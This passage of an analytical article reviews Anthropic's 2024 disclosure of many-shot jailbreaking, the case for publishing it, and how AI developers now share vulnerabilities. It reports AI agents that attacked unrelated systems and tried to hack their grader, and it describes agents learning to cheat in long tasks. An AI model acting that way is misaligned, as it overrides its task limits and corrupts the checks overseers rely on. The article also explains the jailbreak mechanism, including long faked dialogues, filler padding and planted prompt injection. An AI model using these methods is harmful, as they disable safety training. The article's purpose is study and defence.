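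Anil and colleagues also wrote in the checklist NeurIPS requires that they had made the disclosure before submission, so that providers had time to prepare their systems. This doesn't narrow down the date much, because submissions were due in May 2024, when the attack was already public. The blog post's "in advance" puts the disclosure earlier, before the attack became public.

None of these documents gives the names of the companies or academics, the date of the meeting, how much notice anyone had, or what the other developers changed as a result. The paper's bibliography shows that the authors consulted OpenAI's model documentation on 28 January 2024, so the project was under way at least nine weeks before publication. Other companies could have had anywhere from days to months to prepare.

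The amount of notice mattered more to some companies than others. A company that hosts its own model can add a warning to prompts fairly quickly, but retraining takes longer. Meta and Mistral had released the weights of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B for anyone to download, so they couldn't have fixed the copies already on other people's computers, however much notice they had.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic belongs to, may have helped tell other developers about many-shot jailbreaking. The Forum wrote in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) that it had helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published, but it did not say which ones.

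### Anthropic's reasons for publishing

Anthropic gave four reasons in the blog post. One was that the attack had proved hard to stop, and Anthropic hoped researchers would find a solution sooner if more of them knew about it. Some public research did follow, but slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery published their fine-tuning study in 2025, and Panickssery already knew the attack from working on the 2024 paper. SafeEnd, the defense that adds a single refusal at the end of the prompt, is a better example of what Anthropic hoped for, but it came out two years after the announcement. It is unknown whether publication led companies to protect their own models any faster.

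Anthropic also wanted to encourage a culture in which developers and researchers share such exploits openly. This is a good argument for the briefing but a weaker one for the blog post, since companies can tell each other about a flaw without telling the public. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share flaws this way a year after the announcement. Anthropic's example may have contributed to the agreement, but the Forum does not credit this disclosure.

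The third reason, that others would probably discover the attack soon if they hadn't already, is the most convincing. In 2023, researchers had studied versions that used only a few examples, and long context windows were getting a lot of attention. Anil and colleagues also cite a 2023 theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues, which showed that if a language model treats its prompt as evidence and updates on it by Bayes' rule, some sufficiently long prompt can draw out any behavior the model is capable of. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, which applied the same idea to harmless tasks, appeared two weeks after the announcement.

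The last reason was that current models did not yet pose "truly catastrophic risks", though future ones might. Anthropic argued that developers should therefore work on jailbreaks before anyone could use them on a more dangerous model. Its chief executive similarly wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the models of 2023 were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He is not an independent judge of Anthropic's decisions, but the claim is plausible for Claude 2.0.

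It no longer holds for Anthropic's newest models, by the company's own account. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation to slow the development of the most advanced AI and described steps Anthropic had already taken, including pausing the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to the passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

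Anthropic was less cautious in 2024. It released the Claude 3 models that March, while its researchers were working on the paper and before they had finished studying the side effects of their defenses.

Amodei's essay is about releasing models, not publishing attacks, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would do with a similar discovery today. But a company that holds back a model because its filters are too weak can hardly justify publishing a way around those filters by saying the model is harmless. It would have to justify publication with the other three reasons, and probably give developers more time.

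### Publishing without a lasting fix

Anthropic can be criticized for publishing a simple attack before anyone had a lasting defense against it. The usual practice in computer security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines as reporting a flaw to the software's vendor and giving the vendor enough time to address it before telling the public. Anthropic did report the flaw to other companies first, but it is impossible to judge whether they had enough time without knowing how long they had or what they managed to do.

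Anil and colleagues acknowledged in the Broader Impacts statement, which Deep Ganguli wrote, that malicious actors could easily adopt the method and that jailbroken models could do significant harm. They nevertheless believed that the benefits of disclosing new jailbreaks "currently outweigh" the risk of wide adoption. They argued that few organizations yet used language models in high-stakes areas such as defense, healthcare and civil infrastructure, but that many soon would. Models were also becoming more capable, so they thought it was better to find and fix problems early.

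This is a reasonable judgment, but the authors did not try to estimate either side of it. For instance, they didn't discuss how many people were likely to use the attack or how much a delay of a few months would have helped developers.

Two facts limited the immediate danger, but not by much. The standard attack required access through an API, the interface that programmers use, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert a fake conversation history, but API access was easy to get. Anil and colleagues also did not release their code or full dataset, because they said these were proprietary, but the idea is simple enough that an attacker doesn't need their code.

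The case for waiting also depends on a fix being possible. A software company can usually repair a bug and send out an update, which gives a natural date for publication. Anil and colleagues had found no training method that removed the problem, and they acknowledged that fully mitigating the attack might never be possible. A rule against publishing before there was a lasting fix could have kept the attack secret indefinitely, or until someone else published it. They suggested that if no full fix exists, their findings could encourage governments to push harder for responsible development and deployment.

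That caution is hard to reconcile with the NeurIPS checklist, where the authors wrote that they "provide an effective mitigation to the vulnerability". They presumably meant the Cautionary Warning Defense, which stopped almost every attack in their test. A defense can be effective in this sense without being a full solution, but they had not measured its side effects, so another developer could not have safely adopted it on that evidence alone. "A promising mitigation" would have been more accurate.

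### How developers share flaws now

Anthropic could arrange a meeting with its competitors because it knew whom to invite. An outside researcher who finds a similar flaw has a harder time. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each of these three companies accepts reports only about its own products. Recipients do not pass reports on to other companies by default, so a researcher who finds a flaw that affects many models has to contact each developer separately.

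The reporting forms also differ in the information they require. One has 7 fields and another has 53. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model has the flaw, which version it is, and how the user accessed it, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. The means of access matters for many-shot jailbreaking, for example, because the standard attack worked through an API but not through the ordinary chat websites.

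Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that lets a researcher send one report to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases. They developed it with input from 49 experts at 32 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar approach, in which a central body would tag reports by model or type of harm, and companies and government agencies would subscribe to the tags that concern them. It also calls for legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

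In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, which includes the largest developers, signed an agreement to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. By February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks. A member that discovered many-shot jailbreaking today would not have to organize a special meeting to tell the others.

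The agreement is narrower than Anthropic's briefing in some ways. It is voluntary and focuses on risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical and biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Instructions for building weapons would clearly qualify, but the insults and discriminatory answers in the 2024 tests probably would not. It covers only member firms, whereas Anthropic also briefed academics. In June 2026 testimony, the Forum's executive director listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Mistral, whose model was one of the five in the paper, is not a member. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

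Outsiders still can't tell how well any of this works. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the 2026 update names a specific flaw, reports how quickly members fixed one, or sets a minimum period between private notice and publication. Some secrecy about unfixed flaws is unavoidable, but a similar briefing today would probably leave open the same questions as the 2024 one. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) itself called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information responsibly.

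### What Anthropic told the public about long prompts

In the blog post, Anthropic wrote that the rapid growth of context windows had made models much more useful but had also made the attack possible. It called the longer window a "double-edged sword" and concluded more generally that even an improvement that looks harmless can have unforeseen consequences.

Anil and colleagues made the same point to developers. They also recommended that one team check the safety of every product update, even a seemingly minor one, while another looks for new ways to attack it. They warned about fine-tuning services, which let customers train a model further for their own purposes. Researchers already knew that such training could override a model's safety training, and the new attack does the same with only a prompt. A company that offers fine-tuning and long context windows therefore has to deal with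 both problems.

"Unforeseen" is fair in that developers had not anticipated the problem, but they could have. By the end of 2023, researchers had shown that a few harmful examples could weaken a model's refusals, and Wolf and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect longer prompts to be more effective. A developer who took both results seriously could have tested for the attack before extending the context window.

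Anthropic wrote that limiting the length of the context window would be the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but that it preferred a solution that kept the benefits of long inputs for users. Anthropic sells access to models with long windows, so it had a commercial reason to say this. But the benefits are real, as the gains in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* showed.

Limiting the context window would also have been less effective than Anthropic implied. Llama 2 (70B) had a window of only 4,096 tokens but still gave harmful answers to the yes/no personality questions, because many such short dialogues fit in that space. To rule out the attack on these questions, a developer would need a window shorter than those typical at the start of 2023.

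Live Science, in *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier*, wrongly reported that the researchers had found the attack to work on Google's Gemini. Anil and colleagues did not test any Google models. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024) contains the same mistake. The confusion may come from the paper's abstract, which names Google DeepMind among the companies that had introduced longer context windows. Gemini may still have been vulnerable, as Chen and colleagues' results for newer versions suggest.

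### Other risks of long context windows

Anil and colleagues meant many-shot jailbreaking as a simple test case for a broader set of problems. In an appendix, they described several others that long context windows might cause or make worse. They called these educated guesses and noted that much of the analysis overlapped with a 2023 paper by Raphaël Millière.

A model's behavior may drift during a long conversation. The best-known case is Sydney, the model behind Microsoft's Bing Chat, which behaved erratically in long exchanges in early 2023. Microsoft responded by restricting the length of conversations, the kind of limit Anthropic wanted to avoid. Drift is hard to prevent because long prompts can differ from the training data in more ways than developers can train for or test.

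The authors were more worried about drift in agents, which are models that pursue a goal by taking actions over many steps. An agent sees the results of its earlier actions in its context window and can learn from them. If the environment rewards some form of cheating, the agent might learn to cheat during a single task, despite its safety training. AI agents have since caused real incidents, including one that Amodei describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. This resembles what the authors warned about in the appendix, but Amodei does not say that long contexts caused it.

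An attacker can also plant text in a document that a model will later read. The appendix gives the example of a textbook that looks legitimate but contains passages designed to change the model's behavior. This is a form of prompt injection. Several defenses did poorly in *LongPIBench*, which suggests that the authors were right to expect long documents to be a problem. The authors also thought long contexts could make it easier to hide secret messages in ordinary-looking text.

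Finally, a long context window can make a model more capable. A model that doesn't know enough to help someone produce a dangerous substance might be able to help if its prompt included several biochemistry textbooks. Long chains of reasoning could have a similar effect, and might be hard for people to follow. Unlike the other risks, this one doesn't require the added text to manipulate the model. A developer who tests a model only with short prompts could underestimate what it can do.

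Later research suggests that length can weaken safety training even without harmful examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that harmless or even meaningless filler could get past models' safeguards. Lowet and Kurzeja found similar evidence when they padded prompts with a book about horses. These results support Anthropic's general warning about long prompts, but if meaningless text can work, Anthropic's explanation, in-context learning from harmful examples, cannot fully account for the attack.

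The content of the examples still mattered in the 2024 experiments. When Anil and colleagues filled long prompts with examples about discrimination only, Claude 2.0 did not start answering questions about deception, so length alone was evidently not enough in that case. Content and length may both matter, to degrees that depend on the model. If so, a developer who blocks prompts full of harmful dialogues also needs to check that the model still refuses harmful requests after a long stretch of ordinary text.
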